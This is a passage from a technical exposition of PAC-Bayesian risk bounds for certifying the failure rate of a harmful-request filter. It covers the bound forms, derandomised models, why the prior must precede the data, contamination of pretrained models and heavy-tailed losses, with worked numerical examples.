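Foong and colleagues show that many published bounds come from this one argument with a different function in place of kl, sometimes loosened afterwards to get a simpler formula. The version above is the *PAC-Bayes-kl bound* of Langford and Seeger, with an improvement by Maurer. Pinsker's inequality turns it into the *square-root form*, a slightly sharpened version of the bound that David McAllester proved in the late 1990s:

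R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / (2n) )

Suppose the developer trains on 3,000 requests and gets a posterior with an average empirical risk of 2% and a KL of 50. At δ = 5%, ln(2√n/δ) is about 7.7, so the right-hand side of the kl bound is 57.7/3,000, or 0.0192. The largest true risk that satisfies kl(2%, R) ≤ 0.0192 is about 6.1%. The square-root form gives 2% plus 9.8 percentage points, or 11.8%.

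A third form, due to Olivier Catoni, has a parameter β that the developer must fix before seeing the data:

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −β r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − e^(−β))

It has no 2√n term, so it can be tighter than the kl bound if β is well chosen. Rivasplata and colleagues derive a fourth bound from a refined Pinsker inequality. If c is the quantity under the root in the square-root form, this bound is R(Q) ≤ (√(r(Q) + c) + √c)². The table compares the bounds for n = 3,000, a KL of 50 and 95% confidence.

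| Form | Empirical risk 0% | Empirical risk 2% | Empirical risk 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 9.8% | 11.8% | 39.8% |
| Refined Pinsker | 3.8% | 7.3% | 42.8% |
| PAC-Bayes-kl | 1.9% | 6.1% | 39.4% |
| Catoni, β = 1 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 43.1% |
| Catoni, β = 5 | 1.8% | 11.2% | 78.6% |

The kl form is never looser than the square-root form. The difference is largest when failures are rare and hardly matters at 30% empirical risk. Catoni's form is the tightest when the developer guesses β well, but a bad guess can make it much looser. The developer can hedge by dividing δ among several values of β and using whichever gives the lowest bound. With ten values that include β = 1, the bound at 2% empirical risk is about 6.0%, slightly tighter than the kl form. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) instead uses the kl bound to derive a Catoni-type bound that holds for all parameter values at once, with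 a small added logarithmic term.

The kl form is the sensible default for a filter with a low failure rate. It needs no tuning, and a computer can quickly solve for the largest risk the bound allows.

### One model instead of a random draw

The basic theorem bounds R(Q), the failure rate of a filter that draws a new model from the posterior for every request. Such a filter might block a request once and allow the same request later. If 10% of the posterior's models miss a particular request, an attacker who sends it seven times has a better than even chance of success. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient must receive a single consistent answer.

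One solution is to draw a single model from Q and keep it. Alquier proves a version of the bound for this case, with the KL term replaced by ln(Q(h)/P(h)), where h is the drawn model. The 95% confidence then covers the randomness of both the draw and the sample. But the developer has to accept whichever model is drawn, because redrawing until a good one appears would invalidate the guarantee.

Another option is to let the models vote, with weights given by the posterior. When the vote is wrong, models holding at least half of the weight must be wrong, so the failure rate of the vote is at most 2R(Q). In the worked case, this turns 6.1% into about 12%. This is pessimistic, because the models' individual mistakes tend to cancel out, so voting usually improves predictions.

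Leblanc and Germain start from an exact relation that holds for any single model h. Let a be the average error rate of the posterior's models on the cases that h gets wrong, and b their average error rate on the cases that h gets right. Then

R(Q) = a·R(h) + b·(1 − R(h)), so R(h) = (R(Q) − b)/(a − b) if a and b differ

For a majority vote, the worst values are a = 0.5 and b = 0, which give the factor of 2 again. But a is often higher. If three models have equal votes, the vote is wrong only when at least two of them are, so a is at least 2/3 and the factor drops to 1.5. In general, the minimum value of a depends on how evenly the voting weights can be split into two groups. Finding the most even split is known as the partition problem, and software can solve it for the committees in the experiments.

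On each of 12 classification datasets, this method gave the lowest bound for a deterministic vote, often about half the next lowest. However, the bound improves when the weights are hard to split evenly, so the method tends to concentrate them on a few voters, which removes much of the benefit of voting. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its bound was 23.6% for a vote with a measured error of 22.6%. The factor-of-2 method gave a bound of 26.9% for a vote with a measured error of 8.0%. Most people would prefer the second classifier despite its slightly higher bound. On five of the 12 datasets, the method had both the lowest bound and a test error within one standard deviation of the best.

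### How tight the bound can get

The ln(2√n) term loosens the kl form of the bound. The Occam bound has no such term, and in 2002 Langford asked whether it could be removed from the kl form. For the 3,000 requests the term is 4.7, which is small compared with a KL of 50. With 30 examples and a KL of 1 or 2, it is the largest avoidable source of looseness in the bound.

Guan and colleagues remove the ln(2√n) term for a single model from a finite list with equal weights, where their result is the same as the Occam bound. For the general case, Foong and colleagues show that, for a fixed dataset, no convex function used in place of kl in the proof gives a tighter bound than Catoni's with the ideal β. That bound equals the kl bound without the ln(2√n) term. In the worked case, it is about 5.8%, so a different convex function could improve on 6.1% by only about 0.2 percentage points.

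The ideal β depends on the data, so using it doesn't give a valid certificate. But whatever function the developer fixes in advance, the resulting bound can't be tighter on average than the one the ideal β gives. Foong and colleagues left open whether some function always reaches this limit.

The limit also shows why the exact test-set bound is tighter. Suppose the posterior equals the prior, so the model has learned nothing from the data and the KL is zero. The sample then serves as a test set, and the best bound this kind of proof can give is the Chernoff bound. For an empirical risk of 2% on 3,000 requests, the Chernoff bound is 2.7% and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 2.5%. The difference is modest here but grows as the sample shrinks.

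Foong and colleagues compared the two families of bounds on small datasets, under conditions designed to favour each bound. They generated tens of thousands of two-class problems, each with inputs on a line and only 30 or 60 labelled points. For each type of bound, they trained a neural network to read a dataset and output a classifier that minimised the bound's value on average. The PAC-Bayesian versions also learned their priors, and one of them learned its own convex function. The researchers then computed the bounds, at 90% confidence, on 1,024 new problems.

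The learned function and Catoni's bound both gave results almost as tight as the theoretical limit, so a better function could improve them only slightly. When 40% of the data points were used to shape the prior, both were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. But the exact binomial test-set bound, with 40% of the points used for training and 60% for testing, was tighter than all of these.

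But setting aside 18 of the 30 points for testing made the classifiers worse. At that split, the ones with the best certificates had roughly twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayesian ones. A developer who cares more about the filter's actual performance than its certified bound might reasonably choose the PAC-Bayesian version. The problems were artificial and one-dimensional, with bell-curve priors and posteriors, so the result may not carry over to realistic data.

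### What PAC-Bayes offers in return

A PAC-Bayesian bound uses all the data and can also serve as the training objective. It holds for every posterior at once, so the developer can search for the posterior with the lowest bound, and the guarantee still holds for the one chosen. Rivasplata and colleagues call such methods "self-certified" because training produces both a model and its certificate.

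For a simpler bound of Catoni's, the best posterior has an explicit formula. That bound is

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8n) + [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] / λ

for a number λ fixed in advance, and the posterior that minimises it gives each model a weight proportional to P(h)·e^(−λ r(h)). This is the *Gibbs posterior*. If λ = n, each additional miss divides a filter's weight by about 2.7. For large networks the Gibbs posterior is hard to compute, so developers typically restrict Q to bell curves and adjust their centre and width to lower the bound. The KL term then acts as a penalty that keeps the network from straying too far from the prior to fit the training data.

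How tight a PAC-Bayesian bound can be depends on how much of the prior's weight falls on good models. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 500 examples and two classifiers, one that makes no errors on them and one that is wrong on half. A prior that splits its weight equally between the two has an average empirical risk of 25%, yet the Gibbs posterior gets a bound of 6.2%. A prior that puts all its weight on a single classifier with an empirical risk of 10% has a lower average risk but gets a weaker bound of 15.5%, because the posterior can't shift weight to a better classifier. The paper also proves that for most PAC-Bayesian bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how the prior's weight is spread over levels of empirical risk. For neural networks, a prior chosen without any data rarely puts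 much weight on good models, so researchers often train the prior on a separate part of the data first.

In the two-classifier example, the exact Occam bound for the perfect classifier is about 0.74%. When the list of candidates is short, the Occam bound is much tighter than this simple PAC-Bayesian bound.

The alternative to the 6.1% bound is to train the filter on 2,000 requests and test it on the other 1,000. If it misses 20 of the 1,000, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 2.9%. Training on less data would have to raise the number of misses to nearly 50 for the 6.1% bound to be tighter. The PAC-Bayesian bound is therefore unlikely to be the better one unless the last thousand examples are extremely valuable for training or a much better prior lowers the KL divergence. For neural networks too, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes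 the best PAC-Bayesian bounds as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

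## Why the prior must come before the data

A developer could easily get a KL divergence close to zero by training the filter on the 3,000 requests and then centring the prior on the result. The formula would give a low failure rate, but the guarantee would no longer hold because the prior was chosen using the same requests.

### The step that breaks

Suppose 3,000 binary labels come from coin flips. A network large enough to memorise them makes no errors on the sample but is wrong on half of all new cases. After training, the developer sets the prior equal to the posterior, with all the weight on this network. The KL divergence and the empirical risk are then both zero, so the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is ln(2√n/δ)/n, or 0.0026 at 95% confidence. This gives a certificate that the failure rate is at most 0.26%, when the true rate is 50%. The certificate is false for every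 possible sample, although a 95% guarantee should be false for at most one sample in twenty.

Choosing the prior after seeing the data invalidates the step where the proof averages over the prior. For each fixed model, the exponential moment is at most 2√n, about 110 for 3,000 cases, because samples that make the model look far better than it is are rare. To extend this limit to the whole prior, the proof swaps the order of two averages, which, as Rivasplata and colleagues point out, requires the prior to be the same for every sample. A prior chosen after seeing the sample can put its weight on exactly the models that look better on that sample than they are. In the coin-flip example this happens every time, and the exponential moment is 2^3000 instead of at most 110.

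The rest of the proof still holds when the prior depends on the sample. Rivasplata and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that allows this, as long as the formula uses the actual exponential moment. For the memorising network, that means replacing 2√n with 2^3000, which gives a bound of 50.05%.

A prior fixed in advance leads to almost the same figure. Suppose the prior draws a model by flipping a coin for every possible input, and the posterior is the same distribution restricted to models that match all 3,000 labels. The restriction keeps a fraction 2^(−3000) of the prior's probability, so the KL divergence is 3,000 × ln 2, or about 2,079. That raises the bound to 50.1%, even though the posterior makes no errors on the 3,000 examples.

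Leblanc and Germain state the theorem in an order that shows the prior must come before the data: for any prior, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors. Order also matters for one of their bounds on a single model h, which uses the data to estimate how often the posterior's other models err when h is right and when h is wrong. This bound holds only if the developer picked h before seeing the sample. To let the developer pick h afterwards, Leblanc and Germain replace those estimates with limits that hold for every h with certainty.

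### A model linearised after training

The mistake in the coin-flip certificate is obvious, but the same mistake can be hard to spot elsewhere. The 2026 thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* derives a bound for linear models, whose outputs change in proportion to their parameters. The main term of the bound is roughly proportional to r/n, where n is the number of training examples and r is the number of independent directions in which they move the parameters. If most examples move the parameters in the same few directions, r is far below n and the bound is tight, even for a model with many more parameters than examples.

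Neural networks are not linear, but a linear model approximates them well close to any setting of the weights. The thesis calls it cheating to train a network as usual, replace it with its linear approximation around the trained weights, and apply the bound, because the theorem requires a linear model that does not depend on the data and the trained weights were fitted to it.

The mistake is easy to miss because the prior over parameters is the same bell curve around zero for every dataset. But the parameters define a classifier only through the linear model, and here the training data determined that model. The same prior over parameters is therefore a different distribution over classifiers for each training set. A valid version would need a theory that allows the set of candidate models to depend on the data. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus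 and Roger, 2026) reviews work in this direction, which considers only the part of parameter space that training visits.

### What the prior may depend on

*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) states that the prior must be independent of the data used to produce the certificate. To choose the prior, the developer of the filter can still use everything known about harmful requests from other sources, including last year's requests from the same users. If attackers tend to wrap their requests in role-play, the prior can favour filters that detect harmful requests written this way, provided the developer did not learn of this tendency from the 3,000 requests.

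The prior may even depend on the distribution that produces the requests. For example, it could be centred on the average result of training the filter on every possible sample of 3,000 requests. The proof still holds because this prior does not change with the sample the developer draws. But nobody can compute the prior, so the developer can't calculate the KL divergence and has to derive an upper limit for it. Rivasplata and colleagues cite several papers that do this to show that bounds improve when the data distribution is well behaved.

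### Paying for a prior that has seen data

The most common way to learn a prior from data and keep the bound valid is to split the data. The developer trains the prior on one part and computes the bound only on the other, while the posterior can use both. *Self-Certifying Classification by Linearized Deep Assignment* (2022) uses this method because it is simple, and notes that other methods might use the data more efficiently.

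Using some of the data to choose the prior leaves a smaller n for the bound. In the earlier worked case, 3,000 requests, an empirical risk of 2% and a KL of 50 gave a bound of 6.1%. With half of the requests set aside for the prior, the KL has to fall below about 21 to bring the bound under 6.1%. If it falls to 5, the bound is 4.3%.

For neural networks, the KL often falls much further than that. Safder and Kim (2025), in *MAGDrop*, trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They froze everything except the last layer and used another 25,000 pictures to adjust that layer and compute the certificate. When all the layer's weights could vary, the KL was about 8,625 and the bound was 44.4%. When the weights could vary in only 50 directions, chosen using the first 25,000 pictures, the KL was about 11 and the bound was 18.8%.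 Both bounds hold at 90% confidence.

*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) reports an MNIST digit classifier, trained with a learned prior, that had a test error of 2.0% and a certified upper bound of 2.8% on its error rate. There is no standard rule for how much of the data to use for learning the prior. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues compared different shares on six datasets in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) and found that the best share may vary with the dataset. They also had promising results from holding back a little of the prior's data to check the prior before using it.

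In *cross-bounding*, the developer builds a prior on one half of the data and computes a bound on the other, then swaps the halves and repeats. If each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. When both hold, a filter that picks one of the two posteriors at random has a failure rate no higher than the average of the two bounds. In the example, halving δ raises each bound only from 4.3% to 4.4%. But the two bounds are for different models, so the developer can't pool the evidence into a single bound with n = 3,000.

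Rivasplata and colleagues mention a related method, due to Thiemann and others, that spreads the prior over models trained on different subsets of the data. With five folds, each of five models trains on 2,400 requests and is scored on the other 600. The models depend on the data, but the prior only assigns weights to the numbers one to five, and the developer can fix those weights in advance. The KL is at most ln 5, about 1.6. However, n is now only 600, and at an empirical risk of 2% the bound can be as high as 5.3%.

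*A union bound over a grid* suits a prior with a few adjustable settings, such as its width. The developer lists K possible priors beforehand and divides δ among them, as with the list of filters. This adds ln K to the numerator. For a hundred widths, ln K is 4.6, which would raise the bound in the worked case from 6.1% to 6.3% if the KL stayed at 50. A better width will usually lower the bound by more than that.

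*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) also applies a penalty for choosing among configurations. It certifies language models that judge whether a response is safe, using a prior that gives more weight to models with shorter compressed descriptions. Choosing among K configurations adds log₂ K bits, rounded up, to the description, and each bit adds about 0.69 to the KL. Picking the best of five levels of numerical precision therefore adds 3 bits. The method can't accommodate much more than a few settings chosen this way. Choosing each of a million prior weights from a grid of 256 values would add eight million bits, which is far too many for a bound based on 3,000 examples.

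*Differentially private priors* can learn from the same data as the bound. Training is differentially private at level ε if changing one example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The usual way to achieve this is to add noise during training. Only the prior has to be private, and the posterior can fit the data freely. Dziugaite and Roy proved the bound, which Rivasplata and colleagues generalise:

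kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ) + nε²/2 + ε√( (n/2) ln(4/δ) ) ] / n

For 3,000 requests and ε = 0.1, the two privacy terms add about 23 to the numerator. With a KL of 5 and an empirical risk of 2%, the bound is 5.0%, which is better than 6.1% but worse than splitting. At ε = 1, the same terms add almost 1,600, and the bound is 41% even with no errors and a KL of zero. More data doesn't help unless ε shrinks too, because nε²/2 grows as fast as n. A prior trained on 3,000 examples with enough noise to reach ε = 0.1 may also be poor, so a KL of 5 is optimistic.

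Another bound by Rivasplata and colleagues allows the prior to depend on the bounding data, but it adds a correction that remains even when the KL is zero. The prior weights each model by e^(−γ r(h)), as the Gibbs posterior does, with r(h) computed on the bounding data. The correction grows with γ, which sets how strongly the prior favours models that do well on the sample. If the posterior equals the prior, so that the KL is zero, the bound for 3,000 examples exceeds the empirical risk by 18 percentage points when γ = √n. When γ = n, it exceeds the empirical risk by more than 400 points and is vacuous.

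*Recursive PAC-Bayes*, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to keep the evidence that splitting throws away. The data arrive in batches, and the posterior from each batch becomes the prior for the next. With two batches and a number γ between 0 and 1, the risk of the final posterior Q₂ is

R(Q₂) = [ R(Q₂) − γ R(Q₁) ] + γ R(Q₁)

The second batch bounds the difference in brackets, with Q₁ as the prior. Both batches together bound R(Q₁), using a prior chosen before any of the data, so the first batch still counts as evidence. If R(Q₁) is at most 4% and the difference at γ = ½ is at most 1%, then R(Q₂) is at most 3%. However, the developer must divide δ between the steps and use a bound that can handle a difference of losses, which takes more than two values. The thesis suggests this could in principle rescue its linearised model.

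*Certifying Deep Network Risks and Individual Predictions with PAC-Bayes Loss*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, claims to offer a more convenient method. It needs no data split and uses a "localized" prior, concentrated softly near the parameters that standard training tends to produce. The certificates are typically within three percentage points of the test error, even for ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs.

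The validity of such a certificate depends on how those parameters are chosen. If they come from the random starting weights, the architecture or separate data, the ordinary theorem applies. Such a choice is plausible for extremely wide networks, the setting of the paper's theoretical analysis, because training moves their weights very little and a prior around the starting point is already close to the posterior. If the parameters come from a training run on the bounding data, the bound needs a correction term like those above, even if the prior is called "soft". To check a localized prior, one can ask whether it would have been the same had the sample been different.

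### The validation-bound objection

Even when a learned prior is valid, it may be the whole reason the bound is tight. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compare published bounds with and without learned priors. On CIFAR-10, a learned prior lowered the bound from 90.0% to 16.7% for one earlier method and from 58.2% to 16.6% for their own. They then ignored the posterior and computed a Hoeffding bound from the prior's errors on the training data not used to learn it. This bound was at least as good as earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds with learned priors.

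Lotfi and colleagues conclude that these are essentially validation bounds (another name for test-set bounds). The theory limits only how much the model changes between prior and posterior, and the network has already learned almost everything by the time the prior is set. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, agree that this undermines the bounds as explanations of why neural networks generalise. To explain generalisation, Lotfi and colleagues prefer bounds with data-free priors. As an explanation of generalisation should, their bounds get worse when the pixels of every image are shuffled and better when the network starts from pretrained weights.

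However, the argument fails as an objection to using these bounds for certification. A regulator who certifies a filter needs the certificate to be true with the stated confidence but doesn't need an explanation. A bound with a prior trained on separate data meets that standard, whatever the bound is called.

This raises the practical question of why the developer should bother with the posterior. In the example with 1,500 requests for the prior and 1,500 for the bound, if the developer deploys the prior's central model and it misses 30 of the second 1,500, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 2.7%. The PAC-Bayesian bound at the same empirical risk is 4.3%. For it to match 2.7%, training on the second half would have to lower the miss rate from 2% to about 0.9% while the KL stayed at 5.

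Safder and Kim's results suggest the same thing. When they chose directions at random, their lowest bound was 18.25%. It came from a posterior that could vary in only ten directions and had a KL divergence of 1.3 from the prior. About 0.97 of that divergence was present before training on the second 25,000 images began, because they gave the posterior a narrower spread than the prior. Those images therefore served almost entirely as a test set. For a fixed classifier with the same 16.9% error rate on them, the Clopper-Pearson bound would be about 17.2%.

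Anyone who reports a bound with a learned prior should also report the test-set bound for the prior alone, computed on the same examples. If the PAC-Bayesian bound is higher, the PAC-Bayesian step has not improved the guarantee, though it may have produced a better model. Lamb and colleagues avoid this comparison because they do not use a learned prior in this sense. They want to train and certify on the same scarce safety data, and they object that a validation bound does not show which properties of a model help it generalise. But their method relies on a pretrained model, so it still depends on the data used in pretraining.

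### When the pretrained model has seen the data

Almost nobody trains a filter from scratch. The developer slightly adapts a pretrained language model and counts only the adaptation as a departure from the prior. This is the main reason why some bounds for large models are tight, but it is valid only if the pretrained model was not trained on the data used to compute the bound.

Lamb and colleagues state explicitly that their certificates need a prior and a decoder that are independent of the sample. The decoder is everything needed to rebuild the judge from its compressed description, including the pretrained model. In one case, the adaptation of a judge with 8 billion parameters takes only 80 bits to describe. That is too few to store the labels of even their smallest dataset, which has 792 examples, but the pretrained model could easily store them in its parameters. If it had memorised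 those labels, the KL would stay small and the empirical risk would be low, just as in the coin-flip example. Two of their four datasets, BeaverTails and OpenAI's moderation set, were public by 2023, before the judges were released, so the judges' training data could have included them, and only someone with the training records could rule that out.

Akinwande and colleagues face the same problem with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text. They keep CLIP fixed and search for text prompts that turn it into an image classifier, so their prior covers only the prompts. If CLIP's image encoder had trained on the pictures used for the bound, the classifier's real complexity would include the encoder's, which the KL term ignores. OpenAI has not disclosed CLIP's training data, so Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm their bounds are formally valid. They point to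 an analysis by CLIP's creators, in which overlap with the evaluation datasets had a relatively small effect. That is a reason to think the bounds are roughly right, but it doesn't restore the 95% confidence, which depends on independence.

Contamination means exposure to the particular examples used to compute the bound. Pretraining on millions of other harmful requests teaches a model only about the distribution, which the theorem allows and which makes the bound tighter. If the developer knows which of the 3,000 requests leaked into the pretraining data, removing them helps, but the remaining requests may no longer be representative because famous jailbreaks are more likely to have leaked than obscure ones.

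The safest approach is to use requests that users wrote after the pretrained model was finished. The developer of the filter can fix the version of the model first, then collect and label new requests. People will have copied some of them from older sources, so the developer also has to check for duplicates. With a benchmark that has been on the internet for years, no one outside the company that trained the model can establish that the prior came first.

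## Losses with no upper limit

The bounds so far also require a known upper limit on every loss. Failure rates meet this condition because each failure counts as 1, however bad it is, but many other scores have no upper limit. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists several of these, including the squared and absolute errors of numerical predictions and cross-entropy, or *log-loss*, which developers minimise when they train a language model. The log-loss on a word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Financial losses and injuries also have no natural upper limit, and neither do some of the weights that correct for differences between test cases and deployment.

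Suppose the filter's developer wants to limit the expected harm per request, in dollars. Each request has a 0.1% chance of getting through and doing M dollars of damage, and otherwise does none. The expected harm is then 0.001 × M, which is $1 per request if M is $1,000 and $1 million if M is $1 billion. In both cases, a test on 3,000 requests has about a 5% chance of showing no damage, and that result gives no information about M. After such a test, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the failure rate is 0.0998%, only 0.0002 percentage points below the true rate. But a bound on expected harm from the same test could be too low by any amount, because M has no upper limit.

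Rarer failures make this worse. If the probability of failure is one in a million and the damage is $1 trillion, the expected harm is still $1 million per request, but the test has a 99.7% chance of showing no failures.

### What Bahadur and Savage ruled out

Suppose a rule uses 3,000 observed costs to calculate an upper bound on the expected cost, and the bound holds with 95% confidence for every possible distribution of costs. For any filter, there could be a second one that behaves identically except that each request has a tiny extra probability ε of causing M dollars of damage. The test includes none of the extra damage with probability (1 − ε)^3000, so when ε is small the two filters nearly always produce the same data. But the second filter's expected cost is at least εM, which exceeds any given number if M is large enough.

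If the rule gave a bound below B for the first filter more than 5% of the time, it would also do so for the second filter when ε is small enough, and for that filter the bound is false. This holds for every B, so the rule must give an infinite bound at least 95% of the time, whatever the filter, which makes it no more useful than the twenty-sided die that certified filters without using the data.

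*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves a general version for any collection of distributions in which every mean is finite, every real number is the mean of some member, and a mixture of two members is also a member. It follows, as *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains, that if a confidence set contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the collection, it also contains each other number at least 95% of the time. The theorem still applies when the tester examines the data one case at a time and stops whenever they like, so a confidence sequence does not get around it.

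Knowing that the variance is finite doesn't help either. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) points out that, for any rule that always gives a finite interval, there are distributions with finite variance whose mean the interval almost never contains. The central limit theorem still makes ordinary error bars accurate for any one distribution with finite variance once the sample is large enough, but no single sample size is enough for all of them.

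Costs are never negative, so they don't meet the theorem's condition that every real number is a possible mean, and their mean can be bounded from below. If 3,000 requests cost an average of $500 each, Markov's inequality gives 95% confidence that the expected cost per request is at least $25. The argument with two filters rules out only an upper bound, which is the bound needed for a safety certificate.

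### Assumptions that restore a bound

A developer who knows something about how large the losses get can obtain an upper bound. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) notes that non-negative losses are not enough for the classical bounds, including Hoeffding's, which all need a known range, a known variance, or a condition on the *tail*, the part of the distribution that holds the rare large values.

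The strongest assumption is a known limit b on every loss. *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) adopts it after stating the impossibility result. Dividing the losses by b puts them between 0 and 1, so the PAC-Bayes-kl bound and all the others apply, and multiplying the result by b converts it back into dollars. The margin is proportional to b and shrinks like 1/√n, or like 1/n when the observed losses are close to zero. If a test on 3,000 requests produces no losses, the bound is about $1,000 when b is $1 million per request and about $1 million when b is $1 billion.

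A weaker assumption is that the losses are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning at least as concentrated around their mean as a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For an upper bound on the risk R, one side of this is enough: for every λ > 0, the average of e^(λ(R − loss)) must be at most e^(λ²σ²/2). If this holds for every model with the same known σ, a theorem in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every posterior Q,

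R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + σ √( 2 [ 1.1 KL(Q‖P) + ln(10eπ²/δ) ] / n )

The rate is again 1/√n. The factor 1.1 and the constant 10eπ² appear because the proof uses a parameter whose best value depends on the data. Two earlier papers chose this parameter after seeing the data without accounting for the choice in the bound, a mistake much like choosing the prior after seeing the data. The theorem's proof instead groups the possible outcomes by the size of the KL, fixes a parameter for each group in advance and divides δ among the groups. Any loss between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, so the theorem also applies to such losses. For 3,000 requests and a KL of 50, it gives a margin of 10.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 9.8 for the square-root form of the ordinary bound.

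*Sub-exponential* losses may have a heavier tail, in which the probability of a large value falls exponentially. The bound then gains a 1/n term, but the 1/√n term still dominates in large samples. Many plausible losses violate even this condition. The log-normal distribution, a common model for incomes, has a tail too heavy to be sub-exponential, although every power of a log-normal quantity has a finite average.

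For such heavy-tailed losses, the developer can assume a limit m_p on the *p-th moment*, the average of the loss raised to the power p, for some p above 1. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, build on a truncation method from Alquier's 2006 thesis. It splits each loss at a threshold t. The part up to t is bounded, so an ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound covers it, and the moment limits the average of the part above t. With t fixed in advance, this gives

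R(Q) ≤ κ r_t(Q) + γt [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n + m_p / ( (p − 1) t^(p−1) )

Here r_t is the empirical risk after replacing every loss above t with t, γ is any number above 1, and κ = γ ln(γ/(γ − 1)). By Markov's inequality, a loss exceeds u with probability at most m_p/u^p, and integrating this bound over all u above t gives the last term. Raising t makes this term smaller but the middle one larger. The theorems of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues drop losses above t instead of replacing them with t. Their last term is then too small for p above 2, because dropping a loss also removes the part of it below t.

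With t = (m_p n)^(1/p), the margin shrinks as n^(−(p−1)/p), apart from a logarithmic factor. This rate is n^(−1/3) for p = 1.5 and 1/√n for p = 2, and it approaches 1/n as p grows. Halving the margin takes four times as much data at p = 2, eight times at p = 1.5 and about 2,000 times at p = 1.1. The factor κ is always above 1 (1.39 at γ = 2), so the fast rates for large p are useful mainly when the observed losses are small.

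### What high confidence costs

The most familiar assumption of this kind is a known limit σ² on the variance. For a single model fixed in advance, Chebyshev's inequality then gives a margin of σ/√(nδ), while the sub-Gaussian margin is σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). Both shrink like 1/√n, but they respond very differently to a demand for more confidence. With a variance of 1 and 3,000 tests:

| Failure level δ | Chebyshev margin | Sub-Gaussian margin |
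|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.045 |
| 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.068 |

To bring the Chebyshev margin at δ = 0.1% back down to 0.08, the developer would need 150,000 tests.

The first PAC-Bayesian bounds for finite variance had the same weakness. Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, restates one by Alquier and Guedj:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + σ √( (χ² + 1) / (nδ) )

Here the chi-squared divergence χ² measures the distance between posterior and prior. It can be far larger than the KL divergence, because χ² + 1 is at least e^KL. When the KL divergence is 50, the margin is at least 5.9 billion.

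Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues replaced 1/δ with its logarithm and χ² with the KL divergence. Their bound for finite variance is

R(Q) ≤ [ κ r(Q) + 2σ√A ] / (1 − 2√A), where A = γ [ 1.1 KL(Q‖P) + ln(20eπ²√n/δ) ] / n

as long as 2√A is below 1. It needs only the variance, which can be much smaller than the second moment when the losses have a large mean.

For losses that are never negative, there is a simpler improvement. An upper bound on the risk is false when the sample average falls too far below the true mean. Non-negative losses can't drag the average down. It can be too low only because large losses are missing from the sample or too rare in it, and a limit m₂ on the second moment restricts how much those can contribute. Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, used this to prove an inequality for sample averages, which Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026),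 in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, extended to other functions of the data. For one fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ r + √( 2 m₂ ln(1/δ) / n )

The proof's key inequality is e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2 for any u ≥ 0. With m₂ = 1, the margins are 0.045 and 0.068, the same as in the sub-Gaussian column, even if the losses have a very heavy upper tail. But m₂ equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so a large mean widens the margin even when the variance is small. If the losses average 10 with a variance of 1, the margin at δ = 5% is 0.45, much wider than Chebyshev's 0.08.

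The same step shows that non-negative losses meet the one-sided condition in the sub-Gaussian PAC-Bayesian theorem, with √m₂ in place of σ. The next table compares the bounds for 3,000 cases and a KL of 50, and r in the table is the empirical risk. The truncation row uses γ = 2 and a version of the theorem that adapts t to the KL, and the row below it uses γ = 1.58.

| Bound | Known limit | δ = 5% | δ = 0.1% |
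|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian theorem | σ = 1, or m₂ = 1 with losses ≥ 0 | r + 0.21 | r + 0.21 |
| Truncation | m₂ = 1 | 1.4r + 0.43 | 1.4r + 0.44 |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | variance 1 | 2.5r + 0.61 | 2.6r + 0.64 |
| Alquier and Guedj | variance 1 | at least r + 5.9 billion | at least r + 42 billion |

Truncation is therefore unnecessary when the developer knows only a second moment. It becomes worthwhile when the developer knows a higher moment and the observed losses are small.

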